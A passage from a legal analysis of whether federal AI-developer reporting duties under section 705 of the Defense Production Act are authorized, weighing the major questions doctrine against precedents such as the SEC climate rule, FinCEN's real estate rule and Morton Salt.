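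The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* describes a very different industry. The world AI market was worth about $900 million in 1993. Only one specialist AI vendor had sales above $40 million that year, and the companies surveyed together lost about $11 million on revenue of $224 million between 1989 and 1992. Officials sent companies and universities a questionnaire about sales, research funding and foreign competition. Of the 34 companies that answered a question about America's standing, 17 thought the country's lead was eroding and that it was already behind in some areas. Japan's strength in fuzzy logic, a technique for controlling machines such as camcorders and washing machines, was a particular worry.

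This history weakens Chilson's argument that the government had no reason to ask because the United States led the world in AI. The assessment found that the country also led in nearly every aspect of AI in 1994. Officials survey an industry partly to learn whether its lead is safe.

The assessment is, however, a weaker precedent for section 705 than its defenders suggest. It cites as its legal basis two defense authorization acts from the early 1990s, which required the Commerce and Defense Departments to report to Congress on technologies essential to weapons and to American competitiveness. It doesn't mention the Defense Production Act. Officials may have used section 705 to make companies answer the questionnaire, but a government lawyer would need the questionnaire or some other record to prove it. A challenger could add that Congress had asked for the 1994 study but not the AI reports.

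The subject matter also differed. Officials in 1994 wanted to know whether the American AI industry was healthy, not whether its products could help someone make a biological weapon.

### A survey that never ends

Bullock, who thinks the AI reports were lawful, describes how they departed from earlier practice. Officials had used section 705 mainly for single surveys of one industry, each of which ended in a long written assessment. Under the proposed reporting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have collected information indefinitely and used it for policy decisions as they arose. BIS wrote openly in the Federal Register of an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry", and its press release called the duty "new". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected to reporting that would be "ongoing and indefinite".

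Bullock replies that nothing in the Act forbids a continuous survey. The text partly supports this, since section 705 lets the President act "by regulation" and require people to keep records, and a duty to keep records normally continues over time. But the novelty objection is about how officials have used the Act, not what its words allow. The Supreme Court rejected EPA's reading of "system" even though it fitted the dictionary definition.

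If BIS may survey the makers of rocket motors this year and again next year, asking the same questions every quarter does not seem to require a different power. The open-ended questions are a bigger change. A traditional survey has a subject, and a company can see from the form what the government wants to know. Under the proposed rule, BIS could have changed its questions as AI developed, and Bullock expected that its purposes might change too. He considers this flexibility an advantage, but a skeptical judge could see it as the beginning of permanent supervision.

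The January 2024 survey doesn't have this problem, because BIS sent it only once. A company challenging it could have based a claim of novelty only on the content of the questions.

### Production and safety

Mehra mainly argues that Presidents have always used the Act for shortages of tangible things, while Biden used it to collect "abstract knowledge" about a technology that was not in short supply. Mehra concedes that section 705 is worded broadly. But the President may demand only the information needed for "the enforcement or administration" of the Act, and Mehra takes this to mean information that helps secure goods and services for national defense.

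The phrase "abstract knowledge" doesn't distinguish the AI reports from earlier surveys. Section 705 can be used only to obtain information, and an opinion about who leads in fuzzy logic is very abstract information. Mehra also attributes several aims to the reporting duty, such as labeling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination, but these come from the general policy statements at the start of Biden's order, not from section 4.2(a).

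A better distinction is between information about what an industry can produce and information about the harm its products might do. A court that drew this distinction could compare the AI reports with *NFIB v. OSHA*, where the majority thought that OSHA had used its power over workplaces against a danger people face everywhere. A challenger could argue that BIS was similarly using its power to study the defense industry against a danger that AI might pose to everyone. Buchanan's remark about safety before public release would be useful evidence for that argument.

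BIS's reply is stronger for some of the questions than for others. The agency needed to know how many companies were training large models, and on what hardware, to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of more, which is the kind of decision Title III exists for. Questions about cybersecurity also fit, because a military buyer cannot rely on a model that an enemy can disable, and earlier surveys had covered data security. Questions about reliability fit for the same reason. If BIS asked the makers of missile parts how often the parts failed in testing, few people would call it a new kind of power.

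The red-team tests for biological weapons and self-replication are harder to fit under the Act. A model's ability to help an amateur make a pathogen is little evidence of whether the Army can use it in a tank. BIS argued in the Federal Register that the results would show whether the government needed to invest in countering such abilities, or in safeguards to stop foreign adversaries from stealing or misusing the models. That argument connects the tests to defense, but only through several steps. The majority in the eviction case rejected the CDC's argument partly because it depended on a similar chain.

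BIS said in the same notice that its surveys normally cover topics such as employment, production, finances, research and export controls, and that some include "a few non-standard questions" suited to the industry. The questions about dangerous abilities could count as non-standard questions for an unusual industry, but they were among the main reasons for the AI reports, and the White House advertised them as such.

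### Pipelines, baby formula and foreign takeovers

Defenders of the reports also point out that Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far removed from arms production. Bullock mentions that the government used it to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to stop Chinese buyers from acquiring American semiconductor companies. Mehra adds that Gerald Ford used it for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Jimmy Carter for synthetic fuels, and Donald Trump for ventilators.

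Not everyone accepts these uses as lawful. Mehra thinks that Trump exceeded the Act when he ordered meat-processing plants to stay open in 2020, and that Biden did too when he used it to speed up baby formula production. In 2022 Pat Toomey, then a Republican senator, called the repeated use of the Act for such things as baby food and heat pumps "irresponsible", in a statement that Schmidt and Kimbrell quote. These continuing disputes make the past uses a weaker precedent.

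Most of these examples involve government contracts, priorities or money, and concern the supply of something. They help to show that "national defense" in the Act has come to mean more than weapons, but they don't show that anyone had used section 705 to examine the safety of a product.

The use of the Act to block foreign takeovers is different, and it contradicts what Chilson told the subcommittee. Blocking a merger does not lead anyone to produce anything, and its purpose is plainly regulatory. By Baker's count, Presidents blocked six transactions outright between 1990 and 2021. However, Congress wrote a separate section for that power and has since amended it in detail, so a challenger could argue that Congress says so when it wants the Act used to regulate.

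That section and section 705 are both in Title VII, and section 705's placement there bears on whether the reporting power is "ancillary" in Roberts's sense. Cecire (2025), in a military journal, describes Title VII as a set of supporting measures that make Titles I and III more effective, and includes industrial-base assessments among them. A challenger could usefully quote that description. But Title VII also contains the power to stop a corporate takeover, so it is not a collection of trivial provisions, and Baker thought that section 705 could become as important for AI as that power or Title I. The better argument for calling section 705 ancillary is that the President may use it only to help carry out the rest of the Act.

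Baker called this section of the Defense Production Act "clearly written" and the authority it gives "strong", and he suggested using it to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs. He also predicted that using it for AI would bring "challenge and controversy", especially once officials went beyond traditional defense contractors to commercial AI and social media companies. He wrote that AI is a "universal capacity" rather than a weapon or a defense function. He wanted the government to test the limits of the law before a crisis, and thought that people who found the Act too broad should ask Congress to amend it rather than go to court.

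His paper shows that the idea was not a surprise to specialists in 2023. It is less useful as evidence on the legal question, because Roberts drew his inference from what officials had done, and a think-tank proposal is not an official use of the power. If anything, Baker's prediction of controversy suggests that he saw AI companies as a new kind of target.

### How closely should a court describe the power?

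Whether a government action counts as new depends on how specifically one describes it. No earlier President could have asked for red-team results from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because even in September 2024 BIS believed that all or virtually all models in use were below that threshold. But if the demand is described only as "requiring information from industry", officials have made such demands under the Act for decades.

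| Description of the power | Earlier uses | How new it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring information from industry | decades of compulsory surveys | routine |
| Surveying the AI industry | one, in 1994, which names other statutes as its basis | unusual |
| Requiring regular reports with no end date | defenders cite none | new in form |
| Monitoring the safety of AI products | defenders cite none | new in kind |

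The Supreme Court has no rule for choosing among such descriptions, but *West Virginia* gives some idea of how the majority chooses. EPA could have described its plan as one more limit on power-plant pollution under section 111(d), which would have made it ordinary. When Kagan cited the 2005 mercury rule as a precedent, Roberts answered that EPA had based the mercury limit on equipment that plants could install, and had used trading only as a way to meet it. He focused on the judgment behind the limit. In the Clean Power Plan, EPA had to decide how much electricity should come from coal, which it had never done before. The *NFIB* majority likewise asked whether OSHA had ever issued a broad public health regulation, not whether it had ever protected workers from something harmful.

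If a court took the same approach here, it would ask what BIS wanted to decide with the answers. BIS's notice supports the view that it was deciding whether American industry could supply the military with dependable AI, in which case the reports continued the old surveys on a new subject. But the White House's publicity supports the view that BIS was deciding whether AI models were too dangerous, which would make the power new. The majority in *West Virginia* was willing to use a White House fact sheet against an agency, so BIS could not count on a court to accept the account in its notice.

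The government would still have a good reply to the lack of precedent. Roberts's inference from decades of disuse works only if officials had reason to use the power, and nobody had reason to ask about the dangerous abilities of large AI models until such models existed. EPA, by contrast, had been regulating coal plants since the 1970s and could have tried to shift production at any time.

A challenger would answer that other dangerous technologies have appeared since 1950. For drugs, pesticides and nuclear reactors, Congress passed separate laws that let specialist agencies demand safety data, and the government did not have to rely on industrial-base surveys. This is probably the best argument that the demand was new, although Baker notes that BIS does not say whether its published list of surveys is complete.

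A court could reach different answers for different parts of the reporting duty. In *West Virginia* the majority objected to shifting electricity production between kinds of plant, not to the part of the plan based on making coal plants more efficient. A judge could treat questions about computing clusters, training plans and cybersecurity as ordinary survey questions, and find only the red-team questions about weapons and self-replication unheralded. BIS would then have lost the answers the White House had most wanted.

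## Can a duty to report be a major question?

A power can be unheralded and still be small. In *West Virginia*, Roberts also considered the economic and political significance of the power EPA claimed. The AI reports would have cost very little compared with the programs in the Supreme Court's major questions cases.

### What the paperwork would have cost

In the Federal Register, BIS estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, but it did not estimate the cost per hour. At $200 an hour, a plausible average for a mix of engineers, security staff and lawyers, the reports would have cost the industry $1 million a year.

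The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) told BIS that the agency's figure "vastly underestimates" the work, especially with reports due every quarter. CCIA did not offer its own figure, so the table below uses several.

| Assumption | Hours a year | Cost per hour | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's estimate, mixed staff | 5,000 | $200 | $1 million |
| BIS's estimate, mostly outside lawyers | 5,000 | $500 | $2.5 million |
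| Ten times BIS's estimate | 50,000 | $500 | $25 million |
| A hundred times BIS's estimate | 500,000 | $1,000 | $500 million |

In the last row, each of the 15 companies would have about 17 people working full-time on BIS's questions, which is hard to imagine.

The closest comparison is with *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, the 2014 case about greenhouse gas permits. The Court noted that EPA's reading would have raised the yearly cost of administering one permit program from $12 million to more than $1.5 billion. The higher figure is 1,500 times the first estimate in the table, 60 times the third and three times the last. The nearly $50 billion in rental aid in the eviction case is not a yearly cost, so it is fairer to compare it with many years of reports. Thirty years of reports at $25 million a year would cost $750 million, less than 2% of the rental aid.

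The industry's requests also suggest a modest burden. CCIA wanted BIS to collect reports once or twice a year, allow 60 days for answers and accept a short confirmation from companies with nothing new to report. According to Bullock, the AI developer Anthropic also asked for two reports a year and more time to answer. These changes would have reduced the paperwork, but neither CCIA nor Anthropic described a cost that could reshape the industry.

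### Delay, leaks and the size of the industry

Mehra concedes that dollar amounts are "not readily available" but expects the true cost to be larger than the cost of the paperwork. Companies might need new compliance systems and specialist staff, and the reports could delay their products and put American developers at a disadvantage.

The proposed reporting rule did not require companies to delay releasing a model. A company would delay only if it chose to, perhaps because the engineers who had to finish the model also had to answer the questions. That delay could easily cost more than completing the forms. A company that expects a new model to bring in $10 billion a year loses about $190 million in sales for each week it waits.

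A leak is a more serious worry, because a foreign spy would want much of what BIS planned to collect, such as the locations of computing clusters and the protections around model weights. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" but planned to have companies email their quarterly notices. CCIA asked for a more secure method and for an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The Defense Production Act makes it a crime for officials to willfully disclose the answers, but that does not protect the information from hackers.

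Nobody can estimate this risk reliably. The expected loss from a $10 billion theft is $10 million a year if the yearly chance is one in a thousand, and $1 billion if it is one in ten. A court would probably treat the risk as a reason to question the rule's design, because BIS could reduce the risk by building a secure system without giving up any of the power it claimed.

Critics can also point to the size of the industry. Mehra puts the AI market's revenue at more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed his order. This is the weakest of the economic arguments, because revenue doesn't measure how much the reports would change what AI companies do. The trillion-dollar figure in *West Virginia* was a projection of the Clean Power Plan's effect on national output, not the revenue of the power companies. If revenue were the test, almost any compulsory survey of a large industry would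 raise a major question.

### How far the power could reach

Critics have a better argument if they ask what else the government could do under the same reading of the statute. The majority did this in the eviction case when it asked whether the CDC could also order free grocery deliveries.

BIS justified its safety questions by saying that the military will depend on large AI models. The armed forces also depend on trucks, painkillers, mobile phones and cloud storage, so the same reasoning would let BIS demand quarterly safety reports from the companies that supply them. Section 705 also lets the President inspect a person's "premises or property" and take sworn testimony. A judge who upheld the AI reporting requirement might therefore have to consider whether officials could also inspect an AI laboratory to check the answers.

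The government could reply that Congress wrote the inspection power into the statute, so BIS did not have to invent it. Even on the broadest reading of that power, companies would only have to answer questions, produce records and admit inspectors, whereas the CDC's reading of its own statute would have let officials give orders about housing, food and internet service. The lack of a stopping point is a real weakness in BIS's position, but it is less alarming when an agency can only investigate than when it can tell people what to do.

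The critics' worry is more concrete because BIS had reserved the right to ask about topics beyond those in the rule. Its estimate of 5,000 hours was therefore for a questionnaire that could change at any time. Handing over the full record of every red-team test would be a much greater burden than answering ten questions about locks and passwords, and the release of those records could do more damage. CCIA wanted BIS to write a standard questionnaire in open consultation with companies and to consult them again before each revision.

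The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 limits such growth to some extent, because nobody has to answer a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' paperwork. But BIS already had a number for its industrial-base surveys, and it wrote in the Federal Register that the AI questions did not require changing the burden or cost estimates under that number. Without relying on the major questions doctrine, a company could have argued that OMB had approved ordinary industry surveys, not permanent questions about biological weapons.

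### Was the subject politically significant?

In Gorsuch's view, a question can be major because the country is deeply divided over it, even if little money is at stake. Mehra suggests courts could find political significance in the amount of AI legislation. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024, and 80 became law. Members of Congress had introduced more than 120. The few that passed Congress were mostly parts of larger laws and promoted AI research instead of restraining it.

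These numbers show that AI was getting a lot of attention, but not that the reporting duty was a major question. In *West Virginia*, Roberts relied on Congress's rejection of bills that would have created a trading scheme similar to EPA's. Mehra does not identify a rejected bill that would have let BIS collect test results. Mehra does mention SB 1047, a prominent California bill on large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. But that bill went well beyond reporting by requiring developers to write and follow safety plans, so the controversy over it is weak evidence that people objected to a confidential questionnaire.

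In October 2024, Bullock wrote that the proposed reporting rule had received little media attention compared with the California bill, and put "No One Noticed" in the title. A government lawyer could cite this to argue that the country was not having a great debate about the reports. A challenger could cite the letter from 20 state attorneys general and the congressional hearing of March 2024, but both concerned Biden's order, which was much more controversial than the regulation that would have carried it out. A judge would probably consider both the order and the regulation, and the White House's decision to advertise its power to "compel" answers would help the challenger.

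The economic effect of the reports is far too small to raise a major question by itself. To win on this point, a challenger would need a judge to accept that political significance, or a power with no clear limit, could be enough without a large economic effect.

### *Morton Salt* and official curiosity

The Supreme Court gave agencies wide freedom to ask companies questions long before it developed the major questions doctrine. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a federal appeals court had ordered salt producers to stop restricting competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then told them to file special reports showing how they were complying, and they objected.

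Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, upheld the demand. He compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects that someone is breaking the law, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not". An agency's demand is lawful, he wrote, if it meets three conditions:

1. The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
2. The demand is not too indefinite.
3. The information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

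BIS could probably have met the third condition even for the questions about biological weapons, because "reasonably relevant" is a low standard. The actual questions BIS sent could be quite specific, and a court would be more likely to judge them than BIS's right to ask about unlisted topics, which might seem too indefinite.

The first condition is the problem for BIS, because the dispute is about whether section 705 authorized the inquiry. A judge who thought the reports raised a major question would require clear authorization at this stage and might never reach the other two conditions. The FTC's case also differs because the FTC was checking whether companies had obeyed an existing order, while BIS had no AI safety standard to enforce.

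*Morton Salt* helps the government more on novelty. The producers complained that the FTC had not used its power to demand reports in this way before. Jackson accepted that long disuse may be a reason to examine closely whether a power exists, but he wrote that powers Congress has granted "are not lost by being allowed to lie dormant". Roberts gave disuse more weight in *West Virginia*, although he did not overrule *Morton Salt*. The government could also argue that Congress, which passed the Defense Production Act seven months after Jackson's opinion, wrote section 705 expecting courts to be lenient toward official inquiries.

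### The SEC's climate rule

The closest modern parallel to the AI reports is a climate rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, adopted in March 2024 by a 3–2 vote. It required nearly every public company to disclose climate-related risks and explain how its directors oversaw them. Larger companies also had to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions if these were *material*, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision to buy or sell shares.

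On its face, the rule only required information, like the AI reporting order. Some challengers still argued that it raised a major question, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A lottery sent the challenges to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Iowa v. SEC*.

The court has not answered the question. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while the case continued, and in March 2025, after the change of administration, it stopped defending the rule. In September 2025 the Eighth Circuit put the case on hold and told the SEC to decide whether to rescind, change or defend the rule. The challengers asked the court to decide the case anyway, but the court refused on May 21, 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's docket for *Iowa v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. The SEC then proposed to rescind the rule and took comments until August 3.

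The SEC's proposal, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), calls the climate rule "a dramatic overreach" of the agency's authority. It relies partly on the major questions doctrine, according to the law firm Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026) finds that its legal arguments largely match those of the states and companies that had sued. The proposal is weak evidence of how a court would rule, because the SEC took the opposite view when it adopted the rule two years earlier, and its leadership changed in between.

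The SEC's reasoning could still help an opponent of the AI reports. The securities laws let the SEC require information that is "necessary or appropriate" in the public interest or for the protection of investors, and section 705 also uses the words "necessary or appropriate". The SEC now argues that such words take their meaning from the purposes of the statute and do not permit officials to ask for anything they consider useful. Otherwise, it says, it could demand disclosure on almost any topic that interested some investors. A challenger could similarly argue that a broad reading of section 705 would let BIS demand reports on almost any product that interested the military.

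Other parts of the argument are harder to apply to AI. Congress listed 32 items that a company must disclose when it offers shares to the public, and the SEC argues that any items the agency adds must resemble them. Section 705 has no such list. The SEC also says that the climate rule interfered with corporate governance, which the states traditionally regulate. BIS did not plan to ask how a company's board was organized, and it would have questioned at most 15 companies, while the climate rule applied to nearly every publicly traded company.

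### The survey of bitcoin miners

On January 26, 2024, the day BIS sent out its AI survey, OMB gave the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, emergency permission to conduct a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners' locations and energy use. Miners run large numbers of computers to earn bitcoin, and officials worried about the strain on the electricity supply in extreme weather.

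The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued. A federal judge in Texas stopped the survey for 14 days in an *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024). The government settled the case on March 1 and agreed to withdraw the survey, as Fortune (2024) reported.

This dispute was about procedure, which makes it a less useful precedent against the AI survey than it first appears. An agency normally spends several months getting a new questionnaire approved, but the EIA had used an emergency shortcut. The plaintiffs' lawyers objected that the EIA had not shown, as federal law requires, that the shortcut would prevent public harm, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Wins Order Blocking Dep't of Energy's Unlawful Demand for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2024). The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported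 the survey, wrote that the EIA already had authority to collect the information and needed emergency approval only to collect it sooner.

The challenge therefore did not depend on the major questions doctrine, and the settlement left the EIA free to try again through the normal procedure. BIS's proposed reporting rule was less open to this kind of challenge, because BIS had asked for public comment and did not claim an emergency. The case still shows that a company can stop a federal survey within weeks without persuading a judge that the subject is beyond the agency's power.

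### FinCEN's rule on house sales

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury Department's anti-money-laundering bureau, adopted a much larger reporting rule in August 2024. When a company or trust bought a home without a loan from a bank or similar regulated lender, the businesses that handled the sale had to report it. The reports had to include the names, addresses, birth dates and tax numbers of the people behind the buyer.

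FinCEN estimated that the rule would cover 800,000 to 850,000 sales a year and cost between $428.4 million and $690.4 million in the first year. The midpoint is about $680 per sale. In total, it is more than 500 times the $1 million estimate for the AI reports, but less than half of the $1.5 billion a year in *Utility Air*.

Three federal trial judges decided challenges to FinCEN's real estate rule in early 2026, according to the law firm Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*. In Florida, Judge Wendy Berger upheld the rule against a challenge by the title insurer Fidelity. Fidelity's objections included that the rule violated the major questions doctrine, according to HousingWire's *FNF disputes magistrate judge's support for FinCEN's AML rule*. Berger held that FinCEN could treat a whole class of sales as suspicious and could rely on its experience with earlier,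 local reporting orders. A judge in northern Texas also upheld the rule, in a case about Congress's constitutional power over commerce.

In *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026), Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the Eastern District of Texas disagreed with Berger and struck the rule down nationwide. Congress had let FinCEN demand reports of "any suspicious transaction". Kernodle reasoned that a transaction is suspicious only if something about it suggests wrongdoing, and that many honest people buy homes through companies, or without a loan, to limit their legal risks or save on interest.

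FinCEN replied that 42% of the purchases reported under its local orders involved people or companies that had already appeared in other reports of suspicious activity. Kernodle answered that those orders covered only certain places and prices, and that banks may have been reporting too much out of caution. He wrote that if a few criminals could make a whole category suspicious, nearly every kind of transaction would qualify.

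FinCEN also relied on a provision that lets it require businesses to maintain "appropriate procedures, including the collection and reporting of certain information". Kernodle read this as a power over procedures for reporting, not a separate power to demand reports. He compared it to saying that a shop serves "ice cream, including chocolate and strawberry", which most people would take to mean two flavors of ice cream. FinCEN's reading would also make the limit to suspicious transactions pointless.

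Kernodle never names the major questions doctrine in his opinion, but he draws on its ideas. He quoted Barrett's advice in *Nebraska* to be skeptical of "mismatches" between broad claims of power and narrow statutes, and an older Supreme Court remark that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". Barrett treats the doctrine as a way of reading a statute in context, so the line between it and ordinary interpretation is unclear in a case like this. But Kernodle decided what "suspicious" and "procedures" meant and held that the rule did not fit, without first finding the question major and then demanding clear authorization.

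A challenger to the AI reports could use Judge Kernodle's method but not his main argument, because Congress did not limit section 705 to suspicious companies or dangerous products. The closest limit in section 705 is the requirement that the information help in "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. A judge who read those words as strictly as Kernodle read "suspicious" might reject the red-team questions without relying on the major questions doctrine.

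The arguments about history are also familiar. FinCEN's local orders began in 2016 and expired after 180 days unless it renewed them, much as BIS's surveys had each ended with a single assessment. Berger saw the earlier orders as experience that supported a permanent national rule, while Kernodle thought they were too limited to justify one. FinCEN appealed Kernodle's decision to the Fifth Circuit on May 11, 2026, according to Mortgage Professional America's *The case that may redefine how far FinCEN can reach*.

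### Learning facts and controlling conduct

None of these courts struck down a reporting duty because it raised a major question. The government would argue that this is because officials who ask for information do not decide how anyone must behave. EPA's plan would have changed how the country produced electricity, and OSHA's rule would have required vaccinations or weekly tests. By contrast, a developer could comply with the AI reporting order by answering every question truthfully, without changing its model.

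A duty to report does differ from a rule on conduct, but it can still affect conduct, for example by making companies produce information they would not otherwise have. The SEC complains that its own climate rule made a company measure its emissions just to find out whether it needed to report them. Biden's order at first covered only red-team tests that developers had already done. Once NIST's testing guidance existed, a developer with no results from tests based on it might have felt obliged to run them.

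Questions can also suggest the right answer. BIS planned to ask what measures a company had taken "to meet safety objectives", and few executives would want to answer "none", although neither Biden nor BIS had set any objectives. The SEC similarly argues that detailed questions about climate management amount to a model of how a company should be run. Its chairman wrote in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure* (2026) that disclosure duties should avoid "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior".

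How much pressure a reporting duty puts on a company depends on who sees the reports. Companies would have published their climate disclosures, so investors, customers and campaigners could have reacted to them. The AI reports were confidential, which removes most of that pressure but not pressure from the government itself. BIS administers US export controls, and an AI or cloud company that expects to need an export license has good reason not to displease the agency.

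Officials may also collect facts to regulate later. BIS wrote that the answers would help it decide "whether action is needed" to make the defense industry's products safer. Bullock, who supported the rule, called it "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models" (the most advanced ones), and a challenger would certainly quote that. But any later restriction would need its own legal basis, and companies could challenge it then. If the possibility of later regulation made a survey a major question, the government could hardly study any industry before deciding whether to regulate it.

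A judge could test the distinction by asking what would happen to a company that gave complete and truthful answers that BIS disliked. Under the proposed reporting rule, nothing would happen, because BIS could demand corrections only to incomplete answers. If officials had started calling an answer incomplete because the company had not fixed a dangerous model, they would have been using the reports to control its conduct, and the comparison with EPA and OSHA would have been much stronger.

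## Does the Act authorize the reports clearly enough?

If a judge decides that the AI reports raise a major question, the government must show clear authorization from Congress. It can rely on two sentences of section 705. One lets the President obtain information and require reports. The other, which Congress added in 2003, covers studies of the industrial base. Together they are very clear about who must report and how, but much less clear about the purposes the reports may serve.

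### The words of section 705

"Any person" clearly covers companies and individuals, with or without government contracts. The President may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so BIS could use a regulation, as it proposed to do, or a questionnaire, as it did in January 2024.

The words "require such reports" name the tool that BIS used. But "such" refers to a later phrase in the same sentence of the U.S. Code, which lets the President require a report only if it is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", for enforcing or administering the Act. The same condition applies to the sentence's other tools, including inspections and sworn testimony.

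"In his discretion" comes right after "necessary or appropriate", so it most naturally refers to the President's judgment about what meets that standard. He can decide how many questions to ask and how often to ask them. "Appropriate" also gives him more room than "necessary", because a report can be appropriate even if officials could manage without it. But neither word lets him choose the purpose of the report, because Congress fixed that as the enforcement or administration of the Act.

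Officials *enforce* the Act against someone who may have broken it, for example by refusing to put a government order ahead of others. The President keeps the section 705 power for two years after the Act lapses, when officials may still need evidence about earlier violations. BIS did not suspect AI developers of any violation, so the government would have to rely on "administration", which means running the Act's programs.

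Officials do need facts to run those programs. Before using Title I to control a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also generally make a formal determination before using Title III, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A report that helps officials make such findings serves the administration of the Act under any reading of it.

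A challenger could point out that Congress used broader words in Title I. The President may put government orders first when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", while reports must serve the operation of the Act. Congress also gave the President almost exactly the same powers to collect information in *Data collection authority of President*, a section of the U.S. Code's title on the armed forces. There, the information must serve the enforcement or administration of a few specified chapters. The government could answer that Congress uses this wording to grant a broad power to investigate. But Congress changes the end of the wording to fit each statute, which suggests that the ending limits the power.

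The sentence in section 705 also mentions "regulations or orders" issued under the Act. The government would be arguing in a circle if it claimed that the AI reporting order was one of these, so that any report the order required would help to administer it. On that reasoning, the President could justify any demand for information by first issuing an order that made the demand.

The 2003 sentence gives the government a better argument because it makes studying the industrial base a permitted purpose in itself, so BIS doesn't have to show that a loan or a priority order will follow. A challenger could reply that the new sentence would have been unnecessary if the President could already ask about anything connected with defense. But officials had been conducting such surveys for decades by 2003, so Congress was more likely confirming an old practice than creating a new power. The sentence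 still limits these studies to what industry can do for the national defense.

### The tool and its purpose

The government's best reading starts with the text of section 705, in which Congress wrote that the President may require reports. BIS required reports, so a judge would not have to infer any new kind of power. In the earlier cases, officials had to find an unnamed power in a general word or phrase. EPA relied on "system" to move electricity production away from coal, and the CDC relied on "other measures" to stop evictions. Even in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Secretary of Education had to argue that "modify" covered a new program of debt cancellation.

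It is also hard to see what Congress could have added, apart from a mention of AI. If Congress had to name each technology before officials could study it, section 705 would be useless for new industries, which are often the ones the government knows least about.

Challengers can accept most of this. On their best reading, a report must serve one of the Act's other functions, and preparing future AI policy is not one of them. The Act lets officials prioritize orders, lend money and buy goods, but not set safety standards for AI models. If officials want test results only to help them write such standards, they are preparing to administer a different law, which Congress may never pass. Mehra makes this argument and writes that the AI reports seem aimed at "informing future regulatory frameworks" more than at producing or protecting what the national defense needs.

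A challenger could support this argument by quoting BIS, which wanted up-to-date information "when making policy decisions". But the decisions BIS mentioned in the Federal Register concerned the competitiveness of the industrial base and its ability to support the national defense. BIS also noted that the Act treats international competitiveness as directly affecting that ability. The quotation would not hurt BIS's case much unless a judge doubted the agency's stated purpose.

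BIS could have reduced that doubt by limiting how it used the answers. Bullock reports that OpenAI, in its comment on the proposed rule, asked BIS to use them only to ensure and verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". That is close to the purpose Biden gave in the AI reporting order, and it sounds much more like securing a supply than preparing to regulate. The proposed rule contained no such restriction.

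The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the link between a report and the Act's purposes. The Act defines "national defense" to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity". A report has to be linked to something on that list, which does not include the safety of consumer products in general.

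### How close must the link be?

Mehra takes a test for this from *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to the executive branch. In March 1995, President Bill Clinton had barred federal agencies from giving contracts worth more than $100,000 to employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. He relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the President set policies he considers necessary for economical and efficient government purchasing. He explained in the order that permanent replacements lengthen strikes and deprive employers of experienced workers, so the government gets worse goods and services.

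As Mehra reads the case, a presidential order needs a clear connection, or "nexus", with the purposes of the statute behind it, and the chance of a good result is not enough. For AI, this means officials must show how the reports help secure goods and services for the national defense. Arguing that reducing the misuse of AI could, in theory, help the country against its adversaries would not be enough. Mehra adds that an order should address specific, identifiable threats and tangible defense needs.

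*Reich* is an odd authority for this test, because Clinton lost on the ground that his order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which lets employers hire permanent replacements, and not for lack of a nexus. The challengers had complained that he made no findings connecting the order with savings. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, the court reaffirmed that his power under the Procurement Act was broad and did not suggest that he had exceeded it.

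The phrase "very tight nexus" does appear in a second opinion, in which the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Reich*. A challenger should be careful with the phrase, because the judges were describing what would follow from a government argument they rejected, and they objected that it would undermine earlier orders that courts had upheld.

*Reich* does help challengers in another way. The trial judge thought the Procurement Act gave the President so much discretion that a court could not review whether he had misused it. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. The words "in his discretion" in section 705 of the Defense Production Act would therefore probably not stop a judge from asking whether the AI reports served that Act.

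The nexus test is older than *Reich*, and courts have usually applied it leniently. The Congressional Research Service describes six decisions that show how it works.

| Case | What officials did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) | allowed publication of contractors' affirmative action reports | rule lacked the force of law, as no statute contemplated it |
| *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) | required large contractors to follow wage and price standards | upheld |
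| *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981) | required contractors' insurers to keep records and adopt affirmative action | struck down, as the link to contract costs was too remote |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) | barred contractors that permanently replaced strikers | struck down for conflict with labor law |
| *UAW v. Chao* (2003) | required contractors to post notices about union rights | upheld, although the link "may seem attenuated" |
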